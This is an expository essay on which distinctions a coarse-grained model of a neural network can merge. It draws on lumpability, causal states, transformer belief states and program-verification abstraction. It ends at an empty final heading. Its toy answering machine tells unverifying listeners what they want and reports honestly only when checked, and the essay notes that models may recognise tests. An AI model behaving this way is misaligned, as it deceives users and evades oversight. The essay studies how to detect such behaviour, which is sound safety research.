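# Which distinctions a coarse-grained model of a neural network may discard

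## Networks, states and partitions

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines its inner workings by adjusting the strengths of the connections between neurons (the weights) until the outputs are good enough. The people who ran the procedure can print out every number inside the network and still not know how it reaches its answers. Anyone who wants to explain how it works has to simplify, which in practice means treating many different internal conditions of the network as one. A coarse-grained model, or coarse model for short, is a description that merges conditions in this way.

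Describing a gas by its temperature and pressure ignores nearly all the detail about the positions and velocities of its molecules. This is an example of coarse-graining, which Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) define as grouping together the microstates of a system that are equivalent with respect to some property of interest. Their paper, *From cacophony to hierarchy*, presents a framework for assessing AI consciousness that includes a general account of levels of description. They also point out that a description can be too coarse and lose a difference that matters, or too fine and include detail that doesn't. Physicists settled long ago which details of a gas can be ignored, but nobody has settled this for neural networks. The proposed rules disagree most sharply when an honest and a dishonest computation produce the same answer.

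### Activations, states and interventions

When a network processes an input, each neuron takes on a number called its activation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses aᵢ(x) for the activation of neuron i on input x, and a(x) for the list of activations of all N hidden neurons, the ones between input and output. Such a list is a *state*, the full set of activations at some point in the computation. With 100 hidden neurons, a state is a list of 100 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 100-dimensional space. The states that inputs can produce usually fill only part of that space.

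An experimenter can both read and change a network's state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, notes that nobody has comparable access to a living brain. It contrasts this access with behavioural study, which looks only at input-output pairs from a finite test set. Two networks can agree on every such pair and still compute very differently, one using features that hold up in new conditions and the other using shortcuts that fail there.

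Changing a state from outside is an *intervention*. The usual notation is do(x): set this part of the system to the value x, leave everything else to run as it normally would, and watch what follows. Interventions matter because two things can go together without one producing the other. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. Barez and colleagues give a neural version. Suppose a neuron is strongly active whenever the text contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. That is a correlation. If forcing the neuron up or down also shifts the network's output towards or away from blue things, the neuron plays a part in producing the output. (A later variety of intervention, the interchange, copies part of a state from one input's run into another's.)

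### Partitions, cells and macro-variables

A *partition* divides all the states into groups, called *cells*, so that every state falls in exactly one cell. A coarse model refers only to cells, so it does not distinguish between states in the same cell. A *macro-variable*, such as temperature, is a quantity whose values are the cells of a partition.

*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) provides a more concrete case from climate science. The researchers used 13,140 maps of sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific, each a grid of 9 by 55 numbers, with matching maps of the wind. Their algorithm sorted the temperature maps into four cells, a number the researchers chose, according to how the maps related to the wind. It had no information about which years had been El Niño years. One cell consisted largely of El Niño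 patterns and another of La Niña patterns, and the remaining two held ordinary warm and cold coastal waters. The sorting reduces each map's 495 readings to a macro-variable with four possible values.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) point out in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* that the fine-grained state determines the macro-variable, but not vice versa. An intervention that sets the macro-variable to "El Niño" therefore has to put a particular map in place, and the definition allows any map from the El Niño cell. The result is well defined only if every map in the cell would produce the same result.

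Partitions of network states can be very simple. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) records each neuron in a hidden layer as on or off, then keeps only some of the neurons. A layer of ten neurons has 1,024 on-off patterns. Keeping three of the neurons groups these patterns into eight cells of 128, and patterns in the same cell can no longer be told apart. The on-off step also merges states, because it discards how strongly each neuron fired.

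### Stepping and abstracting

So far any partition will do, including one that sorts states at random. A useful coarse model should also run: from the present cell it should be possible to work out the next. Jenner (2023), in *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*, makes this the central requirement. Let F be one step of the computation, so that F(s) is the state that follows s. In a layered network a step might be one layer. An abstraction is a function A that sends each state to an abstract state, and the states that A sends to the same place form a cell. The requirement is that there be some step G on the abstract states for which

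A(F(s)) = G(A(s)) for every state s.

In words, stepping and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then stepping. Mathematicians say that such an arrangement commutes. Equivalently, any two states in the same cell always move to the same next cell. A partition that meets this condition is *closed*.

For example, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a state along, on strings of zeros and ones. The network had to output 0 if the number of ones so far was even and 1 if it was odd. Two cells are enough for this task, because reading a 0 leaves the cell unchanged and reading a 1 switches it, wherever in the cell the state lies. In a network with 100 hidden neurons, trained only on sequences of up to ten symbols, states first spread out into a tree and then,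 late in training, began to merge. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output. Once enough of them had merged, the network's behaviour was fixed for sequences of any length.

Closure fails easily, though. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) works through about the smallest possible example, a network with two weights, a and w. Its output is their product, u = aw, and its target is 2. Here the states are weight settings and the steps are training steps, but the same reasoning applies. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give the output 1, so a partition by output puts them in the same cell. Under training, the output changes at the rate (a² + w²)(2 − u), which is 2 for the first setting and 4.25 for the second. A rule that uses only the current output therefore cannot predict how the output will change.

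Tracking a second number, K = a² + w², repairs this, because the current values of u and K determine their future values. But the pair (u, K) keeps nearly all the detail the merger discarded, since at most four weight settings share a given u and K, and these differ only by swapping the two weights, flipping both signs, or both.

As Jenner explains, two useless abstractions satisfy this requirement perfectly. One gives every state its own cell, so A discards nothing and G is the same as F. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that any circuit, a part of a network that carries out some task, is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". The other abstraction puts all states into a single cell, which discards every distinction between them and makes the next cell trivially predictable. Commuting alone therefore doesn't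 distinguish either abstraction from the odd-even partition.

Jenner proposes two further demands to rule them out. The abstraction should be as small as possible, and it should help to predict the aspects of the output that its users care about. Jenner acknowledges that this leaves a lot vague, and the demands also fail to exclude one of Jenner's own examples, the "black box", which maps every state to the final output the computation will reach from there. One more step doesn't change that output, so the abstract step is to do nothing, and the requirement holds exactly. The black box also meets both extra demands, since any model that predicts the output has to separate states with different final outputs, and the black box separates nothing else. So a partition can be closed, minimal and perfectly predictive of the output while containing no information about how the network computed it.

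Exact closure is rare in practice. Jenner expects most abstractions of real networks to leak, meaning that the next cell depends a little on the state inside the present one. A version of the theory that allows for leaks would need probabilities over inputs or states. Chalupka and colleagues say in the El Niño study that the conditions for a non-trivial macro-variable almost never hold exactly, so scientists who use macro-variables presume that they hold approximately. One reader of Jenner's agenda objected that leaks should therefore be the main subject, not an afterthought. Jenner agreed that nearly all useful abstractions leak but thought many of the difficulties already appear in the exact case, which is easier to study. The exact case seems to me the right starting point for comparing criteria only if leaks are considered later, because even a small leak can occur at the dangerous states.

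### Describing a part exactly or the whole roughly

Jenner's earlier *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (2022) contrasts two ways to make a network manageable. One is to merge states, and the other is to explain one part fully and leave the rest alone. The paper's terms come from mathematics, where a subset keeps only some elements of a set and a quotient keeps all of them but merges some together. Explaining one part therefore gives a subset, and merging states gives a quotient. A summary of a book is like a quotient because it covers the whole book but loses the exact wording, whereas a single chapter, like a subset, keeps the wording of one part and omits the rest.

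Much interpretability research takes subsets. One well-known study traces the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to pick the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. It explains a narrow range of inputs in great detail. By contrast, the claim that an image network detects curves and edges in its early layers and combines them into more complex features later is a quotient, because it covers the whole network but predicts no output exactly. Jenner includes only accounts of the internal structure here, which excludes methods that fit a simpler function to the network's outputs.

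Explaining part of a network and describing the whole network coarsely converge as the explained part grows and the description gets finer. Jenner's example is a network for modular addition (clock arithmetic) whose algorithm researchers worked out almost completely. Keeping three neurons out of ten selects a subset of the neurons but also forms a quotient of the states. The difference between the two approaches still matters because they fail differently. An account of one circuit can leave out unusual inputs. A quotient discards distinctions by partitioning the states, and the partition has to put every state somewhere, including states that its designer never thought about. If it groups a harmful state with harmless ones, the coarse model will treat that state as harmless.

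### A machine with eight states

A toy case makes the mergers easy to inspect. Imagine a machine that answers yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its state is a triple (o, w, c) in which each entry is 0 or 1:

- o is the answer the machine has worked out, which we take to be correct;
- w is the answer the listener wants to hear;
- c is 1 if the listener can check the answer and 0 if not.

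The machine's output is co + (1 − c)w, which equals o if c = 1 and w if c = 0. It gives its own finding to a listener who could tell if it reported something else, and gives any other listener the answer they want. An output's *route* is the internal process that produces it, and this machine has two routes.

| State (o, w, c) | Output | Is the output true? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | yes | listener's wish |
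| (0,0,1) | 0 | yes | own finding |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | no | listener's wish |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | yes | own finding |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | no | listener's wish |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | yes | own finding |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | yes | listener's wish |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | yes | own finding |

The four states that give the output 1 are (1,0,1), (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), and the partition by output puts them all in one cell. In (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), the answer is true and comes from the machine's finding, as one would hope. In (0,1,0), the machine's finding is "no", but it outputs "yes" because the listener wants a yes and can't check. In (1,1,0), the answer is true only because the listener happens to want the true answer, and it doesn't depend on the machine's finding. Merging by output therefore hides both the false answer and the true answer that didn't come from the finding.

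Jenner takes seriously the objection that how a network produces its outputs doesn't matter as long as they are good, since outputs are what affect people. A short, readable program guaranteed to closely match a network's outputs would be very useful, even if it used a different algorithm. But that guarantee is hard to get. Jenner's hypothesis is that for complicated computations, the most practical way to match outputs across many inputs is to match the internal structure, though Jenner admits to having little support for this beyond its plausibility. The eight-state machine at least shows why one might believe it. Someone who has only seen the machine answer listeners who can check will conclude that it outputs its own findings, and will be wrong about its answers to listeners who can't check and want to hear something else.

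### What "may discard" depends on

There are 4,140 ways to partition eight states. Whether a given partition is safe depends on the question asked and on the inputs and interventions considered.

Which states a model can merge depends on the question it has to answer. Predicting the output requires only the partition by output. Telling whether the answer is true requires separating (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) from the other six states. Telling the route requires dividing the states by c. None of these partitions is a finer version of another, so a model that answers one of the questions perfectly can be useless for the next. A model that answers all three needs six cells. It can merge only (1,0,1) with (1,1,1) and (0,0,1) with (0,1,1), where what the listener wants doesn't affect the output.

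A bad partition can look good on a limited range of inputs. If every listener can check, only the four states with c = 1 ever occur, the output always equals o, and merging by output hides no falsehood. This is a concern for testing because somebody can usually check during a test, and Barez and colleagues list among the limits of behavioural testing that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Jenner gives a similar example, in which it is much less clear that part of an image network is a tree detector if its inputs are pure white noise. The assessment also depends on whether the coarse model should hold for each input or for a typical one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves its commuting requirement for each fixed context and then for a probability distribution over contexts. If only the distribution is used, a state such as (0,1,0) that occurs once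 in ten thousand questions hardly affects the score.

Interventions impose a stricter requirement. In the version that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* uses, intervening on the network and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. This requirement depends on which interventions are permitted, and a larger set allows fewer mergers. For example, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) both give a true 1, so the output alone does not distinguish them. Setting w to 0 changes the output of the first to 0 and leaves that of the second at 1, while setting o to 0 does the reverse.

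The two mergers that preserve the answers to all three questions do so only if c is left unchanged. In (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), the listener's wish does not affect the output because the listener can check. If c is set to 0, the first state outputs a false 0 while the second still outputs 1. The states (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) also give different outputs when c is set to 0. Someone who wants to know the output, its truth and its route, and also what would happen if the listener could no longer check, therefore needs a partition with a separate cell for every state.

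## Merging states that lead to the same future behaviour

Two states that give the same output now may behave differently at the next step, and a model that merges them cannot predict that difference. A stricter rule is to merge states only if they also lead to the same future behaviour. Probability theorists and physicists worked out this rule long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They have an exact test for whether a partition of the states obeys it and a method for constructing the coarsest partition that does. Since 2024 there has also been experimental evidence that trained networks keep the distinctions this partition requires.

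### Closed partitions when chance is involved

The closure condition in the previous section applied to steps with a fixed result, but in many systems the next state is random. In a *Markov chain*, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. A language model that samples each word from the probabilities it computes is a Markov chain if its state includes the text so far.

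Write p(s → s′) for the probability of moving from state s to state s′. A partition is *strongly lumpable* if, for any two states s and t in the same cell and for every cell B,

Σ p(s → s′) = Σ p(t → s′), with both sums over all s′ in B.

A partition is strongly lumpable if all the states in a cell have the same total chance of moving into any given cell. If every transition probability is 0 or 1, this is the earlier closure condition. The lecture notes *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) give Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the sequence of cells is itself a Markov chain, from every starting distribution, if and only if the partition is strongly lumpable.

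The condition can fail with only three states. Suppose state 1 moves to state 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to state 2, state 2 moves to state 3 with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is, and state 3 always moves to state 1. Put states 1 and 2 in one cell and state 3 in another. Just after the system leaves state 3, its chance of going straight back is 0.1. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.5 at each later step until it returns. Predicting whether the system will leave the merged cell therefore requires knowing how long it has been there. If both probabilities were 0.3, the chance of leaving would be 0.3 whatever had happened before, and the coarse model would need no other number.

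A coarse model can also be correct only for particular starting distributions, a property called *weak* lumpability. For example, the chance of leaving the merged cell might still be 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, while every move into or within the cell is equally likely to land on either state. If the two states are also equally likely at the start, the average chance of leaving is 0.3 at each step and the cells form a Markov chain. But if someone deliberately puts the system in state 1, the chance of leaving at the next step is 0.1 and the coarse model is wrong. A coarse model of a neural network could similarly be right about ordinary inputs and wrong about one that someone chose deliberately.

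Strong lumpability can allow a coarse model to merge a very large number of states. Chakraborty's main example is the Ehrenfest urn, in which N numbered balls are split between two urns in one of 2ᴺ possible arrangements, and each step moves a randomly chosen ball to the other urn. A coarse model that only counts the balls in the first urn is strongly lumpable, because when that urn holds k balls, the count falls with probability k/N, whichever balls they are. For 100 balls, the exact arrangement carries 100 bits of information in the long run, and the count carries about 4.4. The other 95 or so bits don't affect how the count will change.

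The distinctions lost in merging may still matter for other questions. Chakraborty also constructs a chain of four states in which state 1 often moves to state 2 but state 2 never moves directly to state 1, so the chain run backwards would contain impossible moves. The partition that merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 is strongly lumpable, and the merged chain switches cells with probability 0.5 at every step, so it looks the same in both directions. The coarse model predicts its own future as well as any model could, but it completely hides the one-way movement between the original states.

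### Merging histories by their futures

Lumpability is a test for a partition that someone has already proposed. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of chaos theory, supplies the partition. Its central definition appears in Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, which asks why some macroscopic descriptions of matter are better than others. Take everything a process has produced so far, its history h. Two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for everything still to come:

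h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

The resulting cells are the *causal states* of the process. Paul Riechers, a physicist who applies the theory to neural networks, told Filan in episode 36 of the podcast AXRP that the rule is "don't distinguish pasts that don't distinguish themselves for the purpose of prediction". Jenner's black box follows the same rule but keeps only the eventual output, whereas causal states cover a whole stream of outputs.

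Shalizi and Moore call a partition *prescient* if it keeps all the information that the past holds about the future. The partition into causal states is prescient, and every other prescient partition refines it, except on histories with probability zero. It is therefore the coarsest partition that loses no predictive information. The causal states also form a Markov chain, so the partition is closed. The partition with a single cell is closed too, but Shalizi and Moore exclude it because it gives no information about the observations.

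People still choose what to observe. On Shalizi and Moore's account, they start with the quantities they can measure and care about. If these don't predict their own future, people look for further quantities and refine the partition, and they can stop when the partition predicts its own future. The refinement needed from a given starting point depends on the system. For a neural network, someone who starts from the outputs will end up with only the distinctions that matter to outputs.

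*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points to the same construction in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, where predictive state representations also define a state by what it predicts. The name "causal states" is a little misleading, because the definition uses only conditional probabilities and involves no interventions. The causal partition, by contrast, merges states by what happens when somebody sets them.

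Two histories can give the same odds for the next output but different odds for later ones, so a match on the next output is not enough to justify merging them. Suppose a source endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 0 then 1 can infer that the random digit comes next. If the observer sees 1 then 0 instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The odds for the next digit are even in both cases, but the predictions for the digit after it differ. That digit is certain to be 0 in the first case, while in the second it will be 1 if the next digit is 0, and random if the next digit is 1. A model that merged the two histories would therefore make worse predictions one step later.

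### Belief states in transformers

This process is an illustration from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, which looked for such distinctions inside trained networks. The source is a *hidden Markov model*: it moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move, and an observer sees only the symbols. The best an observer can do is to maintain a *belief state*, a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states given the symbols so far. When the symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

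η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Each belief state implies probabilities for the entire future. For a process whose statistics don't change over time, the belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states.

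A network trained only to predict the next symbol should arguably keep more information than it needs for that symbol, because any difference in the distant future will eventually become a difference in some next symbol. A theorem from 2001 makes this precise for recurrent networks, which have to carry all their information about earlier symbols in their state. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can access earlier positions in the text, so Shai and colleagues treated the claim as a hypothesis to test for transformers.

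Their first source has three hidden states and three symbols, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a transformer on its output and recorded the activations in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers (64 in this model) that every layer reads and adds to. A linear regression from these activations to the correct beliefs recovered the fractal. The pattern sharpened during training, and it held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

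The second source is more directly relevant to merging. It produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this source can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. If the network merged states by next output, the distances between its internal representations should follow the distances between next-bit predictions. The representation distances followed the prediction distances only weakly (R² = 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect fit) but followed the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95), so the network had kept states separate even when they gave the same next-bit prediction.

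The belief states could be read from all the network's layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. The final layer only has to support the next prediction, so a network can drop other distinctions there. A partition of final-layer states could therefore look complete and still miss distinctions that the network represents elsewhere.

The sources in these experiments had only three to five hidden states. The researchers showed that the networks' beliefs can be read off, but not that the networks compute them by anything like Bayes' rule. The first regression picks out a two-dimensional pattern in a 64-dimensional space, which leaves open what the remaining dimensions do. The networks may therefore also keep distinctions that they do not need for prediction.

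### From toy networks to language models

Later work studies ordinary language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these sources, 30 of which were new designs. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. From that point, linear probes recovered the correct belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and source. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs did very badly. For two of the four families of sources, the activations also contained clearly more information about the beliefs than next-letter predictions could explain.

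Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief over the last ten letters with the encoding of a different belief, and the model's prediction shifted to the one that the new belief implied. Implanting a random belief instead did not produce the target prediction. This is good evidence that the models use the information that the probes decode. It is weaker evidence about whether the models distinguish states that share a next output, because a belief includes the next-letter prediction, which could have produced the effect alone. To separate the two, the researchers changed beliefs in a direction that leaves the next-letter prediction unchanged. The change carried through to later layers, but whether it affects any later prediction is unresolved.

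In most combinations of model and source, a decoder trained on the activations predicted the letters better than the model's own output did. So the activations contained distinctions that the output did not fully use, and a partition based on observed behaviour would miss some of them.

Networks can also discard information that prediction requires. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences that combined five hidden processes. Representing every joint possibility takes 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately takes only 10 in total. When the processes were independent, the activations settled into about 10 dimensions, although the network had room for many more. When the researchers linked the processes, so that the compact form lost information, the networks still learned that form first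 and only gradually added dimensions. For part of training, then, these networks merged states that the best predictor would keep separate. The optimal partition suggests what a well-trained network is likely to distinguish, but one still has to check what a particular network does.

There is little evidence from natural language so far. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained language models for belief-like shapes, using a tool that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Only one of its candidate clusters had support from both prediction and intervention. This kind of search is much harder than the tests with artificial sources because natural text has no known list of hidden states to compare against.

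### Three kinds of closure

Causal states describe the best prediction of a whole process, but a coarse model needs to predict only its own cells. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) asked when a coarse process can do this without information about the detailed states, much as we can predict what a computer program will do without tracking the electrons in the chip. Let X be the detailed process and Z = f(X) the coarse one, where f sends each state of X to its cell. They define three ways in which Z can be self-contained.

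| Closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | Past cells predict future cells as well as past states do |
| Causal | The distinctions between past states that matter for future cells are all visible in the past cells |
| Computational | The causal states of Z are a merger of the causal states of X |

Informational closure requires I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), where I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another.

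Their first theorem is that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If detailed knowledge doesn't improve the predictions, the coarse level already contains every distinction that affects it. Their second theorem is that either kind of closure implies computational closure. Computational closure doesn't imply the other two, however. For example, the deceptive three-state chain leaves the merged cell with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, and is equally likely to land on either state. In the long run the merged process has two causal states, "in the merged cell" and "in state 3". It is computationally closed because these are mergers of the original three. It isn't informationally closed, because learning that the system is in state 1 changes the chance of leaving from 0.3 to 0.1.

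A third theorem shows that strongly lumpable mergers of the causal states of X give coarse processes with all three kinds of closure. Weakly lumpable mergers guarantee only computational closure, which can fail when the distribution of states departs from the usual one. Strong lumpability is therefore the better requirement for safety purposes, since the inputs that cause trouble are often unusual.

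One of the examples in the paper is a neural network. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which every neuron is on (1) or off (−1) and the connections store a number of patterns. Let Z_μ be the similarity between the network's present state and stored pattern μ. Substituting the formula for the connection weights shows that the input to neuron j is

h_j = Σ p_jμ Z_μ, summed over the patterns μ,

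where p_jμ is the value of neuron j in pattern μ. The similarities alone therefore fix the probabilities of the whole next state. With five stored patterns, five numbers suffice, however many neurons there are. The result depends on how the designer set the weights, and nothing similar is guaranteed for a network that got its weights from training.

Rosas and colleagues qualify their use of the word "causal". Their definition compares conditional probabilities, and it supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description leaves nothing out. This condition is easier to meet for an artificial network, where every activation is available, than for a brain. But the comparison covers only states that occur in the data, so the earlier warning about rare inputs still applies.

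Closure also doesn't make a coarse model relevant. If part of a system is pure noise, unconnected to the rest, a coarse model that tracks only the noise has both informational and causal closure. Rosas and colleagues deal with this case by comparing causal states. The noise has only one, so it counts as trivial. This comparison removes levels at which nothing is computed, but it doesn't show which of the remaining levels contains what a user needs to know.

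### The smallest indistinguishable model

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies the same mathematics to the design of simulated worlds for testing AI agents. Developers may want to test an agent in such a world before releasing it, but a detailed simulation takes a lot of computation. Like the brain in a vat in the philosophical thought experiment, the agent has access only to its own actions and the outcomes it observes. The simulation therefore needs to reproduce only the probabilities of outcomes given actions, and can discard everything else about the world.

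The basic method is *bisimulation*, which treats two states of the simulated world as equivalent if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of each outcome and of moving into each group of equivalent states. This is strong lumpability with actions added and a requirement that outputs match. Merging equivalent states leaves all outcome probabilities unchanged, so no agent, however capable, could detect the merger.

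Reducing an arbitrary world model by bisimulation may not produce the smallest possible model. But if a model contains only information available from past actions and outcomes, bisimulation always reduces it to the same minimal model, the *ε-transducer*. Its states are causal states adapted to a system with inputs, and it contains everything an agent could learn about its world from its own experience.

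A model can be smaller than the one bisimulation gives, because bisimulation merges only states with identical futures. It keeps a state whose predictions are a weighted mixture of other states' predictions, even though that state is redundant. Removing such a state can require negative "probabilities". The resulting models give correct probabilities for all outcomes with the fewest possible states, but they can't be run step by step, because a state can't occur with probability −0.2. Rosas and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between economy and interpretability, and that no single model is best for every purpose.

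Much of this work on models of an agent's surroundings also applies to models of a network, with prompts as the actions and replies as the outcomes, because the definitions require only inputs, outputs and internal states. The formalism also covers processes inside an agent, and a follow-up, *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025), uses related methods to split the causal states of an AI system into separate parts. Merging a network's states by bisimulation produces a coarse model that gives every possible reply to every sequence of prompts with the same probability as the network. As with models of surroundings, the smallest faithful model of a network may be harder to understand than a larger one.

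The designer of a test world can merge states that lead to the same future behaviour because the aim is a substitute that the agent can't tell from the original, so any detail the agent can't detect is unnecessary. This reason doesn't carry over to inspecting a network, where a person may be looking for details that no exchange of prompts and replies would reveal.

*AI in a vat* also considers how to find out how a bad outcome came about. It proposes models that run backwards from the outcome, and proves that only some models can do this while still giving the right probabilities. A minimal predictive model is poorly suited to this work because it discards everything about the past that no longer affects the future, which may include how the network reached an answer.

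### The answering machine on a second turn

The eight-state machine illustrates a benefit and a limitation of the rule. Its state is (o, w, c), where o is its own finding, w is the answer the listener wants, and c is whether the listener can check. If we add a second turn in which the question is the same and the listener can always check, the step sets c to 1 and leaves o and w unchanged, so the second output is o.

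The partition by first output is no longer enough, because its cell for output 1 contains (0,1,0), which gives 0 on the second turn, and three states that give 1 again. If we merge only states that agree on both outputs, the two cells become four.

| First output | Second output | States in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,1) |
| 0 | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) |
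| 1 | 0 | (0,1,0) |

The two states that give a false first answer, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), now each have their own cell, because the machine's second answer contradicts its first once the listener can check. Building the partition did not require knowing which answers were false. This is an advantage over merging by present output, but it depends on what changes in the second turn. If the same listener came back still unable to check and wanting the same answer, every output would repeat, and the partition would again have two cells, with false answers grouped with true ones.

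The state (1,1,0) is still merged with (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). It reaches its first answer by a different route, but both its answers match theirs. More turns of the same kind won't separate them, since the output will be 1 on every one. The four-cell partition is closed and predicts every later output perfectly, so it is complete by this section's standards.

A second turn on which the listener wanted a "no", with the ability to check unchanged, would reveal (1,1,0), just as setting w to 0 did earlier. Merging by future behaviour therefore keeps two routes apart only if they lead to different behaviour in at least one of the futures the modeller includes. A modeller who needs to keep (1,1,0) apart regardless of which futures are included has to require it separately, for instance by adding a safety label to the partition.

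## Keeping a stated safety property when states are merged

Merging by future behaviour left the answering machine's state (1,1,0) in a cell with honest states, so a modeller who wants it kept apart has to require that separately. Engineers in program verification, who check computer programs and chips, have a similar problem. A chip has far too many states to examine one by one, and only some of the differences between them affect safety. The standard method is to specify which states are unsafe before merging any, and then never put a safe state and an unsafe one in the same cell.

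### Labelling first, splitting afterwards

A *label* is a statement that is either true or false of each state, such as "the answer is false". *Partition refinement* starts with the coarsest partition that keeps the labels, in which two states share a cell exactly when they agree on every label. This partition usually isn't closed, so the algorithm finds a cell in which some states move next into a cell B and others don't, splits it into those two groups, and repeats until no cell needs splitting.

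The algorithm separates two states only when no closed partition that keeps the labels could merge them, so it ends with the coarsest such partition. The result is a bisimulation, as in the previous section, except that the modeller's labels are used alongside the outputs or instead of them.

*Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) reports that Paige and Tarjan's widely used partition refinement algorithm takes time at worst proportional to m log n for a system with n states and m transitions. The time per state is small, but a layer of 100 on-off neurons already has about 10³⁰ states, so nobody can run the algorithm on a large network by listing its states.

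### Two labels on the answering machine

Each of the eight states is a triple (o, w, c), where o is the machine's finding, w is the answer the listener wants, and c is 1 if the listener can check. The table shows the cells we get by keeping the output and one safety label.

| Output | Label | States in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | answer is false | (1,0,0) |
| 0 | answer is true | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,1) |
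| 1 | answer is false | (0,1,0) |
| 1 | answer is true | (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) |
| | | |
| 0 | follows the listener's wishes | (0,0,0), (1,0,0) |
| 0 | follows its own finding | (0,0,1), (0,1,1) |
| 1 | follows the listener's wishes | (0,1,0), (1,1,0) |
| 1 | follows its own finding | (1,0,1), (1,1,1) |

The label "the answer is false" gives cells of sizes 1, 3, 1 and 3, the same four cells as in the two-turn example. It leaves (1,1,0) with the honest states because the answer there happens to be true. The label "the answer follows the listener's wishes" gives four cells of two states each and separates (1,1,0) from the honest states. But it merges (1,1,0) with (0,1,0), where the answer is false, so a model with these cells doesn't record whether the listener got a true answer.

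When the second turn is added, the listener can always check, so c becomes 1. The partition by falsehood is already closed. The partition by wishes is not, because (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) share a cell but give 0 and 1 on the second turn. Refinement has to split this pair and, for the same reason, (0,1,0) and (1,1,0). The result has six cells, the same six that a model needs to give the output, its truth and its route. In this case, requiring closure recovered the truth of the answers without a label for it, but only because the listener on the second turn could check.

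### Coarse models that allow too much

Closure can require a great many splits, but a safety proof often doesn't need it. The alternative is *over-approximation*, which means building a coarse model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) let the coarse model move from cell A to cell B if at least one state in A can move to at least one state in B, and let it start in any cell that contains a possible starting state.

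Every run of the real system then corresponds to a run of the coarse model. So if no run of the coarse model reaches a bad cell, no run of the real system reaches a bad state. This guarantee is called *soundness*. Clarke and colleagues prove it for a large class of properties that concern every possible run, provided the states in each cell match on the labels the property uses. The guarantee doesn't extend to claims that something is possible, because a coarse model might contain a way to shut a machine down that the real machine lacks.

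The rule also deals with leaks, because a single state is enough to add a transition, however rarely it occurs.

Merging states can cause false alarms, where the coarse model violates a property that the real system satisfies. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose we want to prove that it always turns red again eventually, and we merge green and yellow into a single cell, "go". Because green moves to yellow, the coarse model can move from "go" to "go", and it can do so forever. It therefore has a run in which the light never returns to red, although the real light has no such run.

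### Using false alarms to choose the splits

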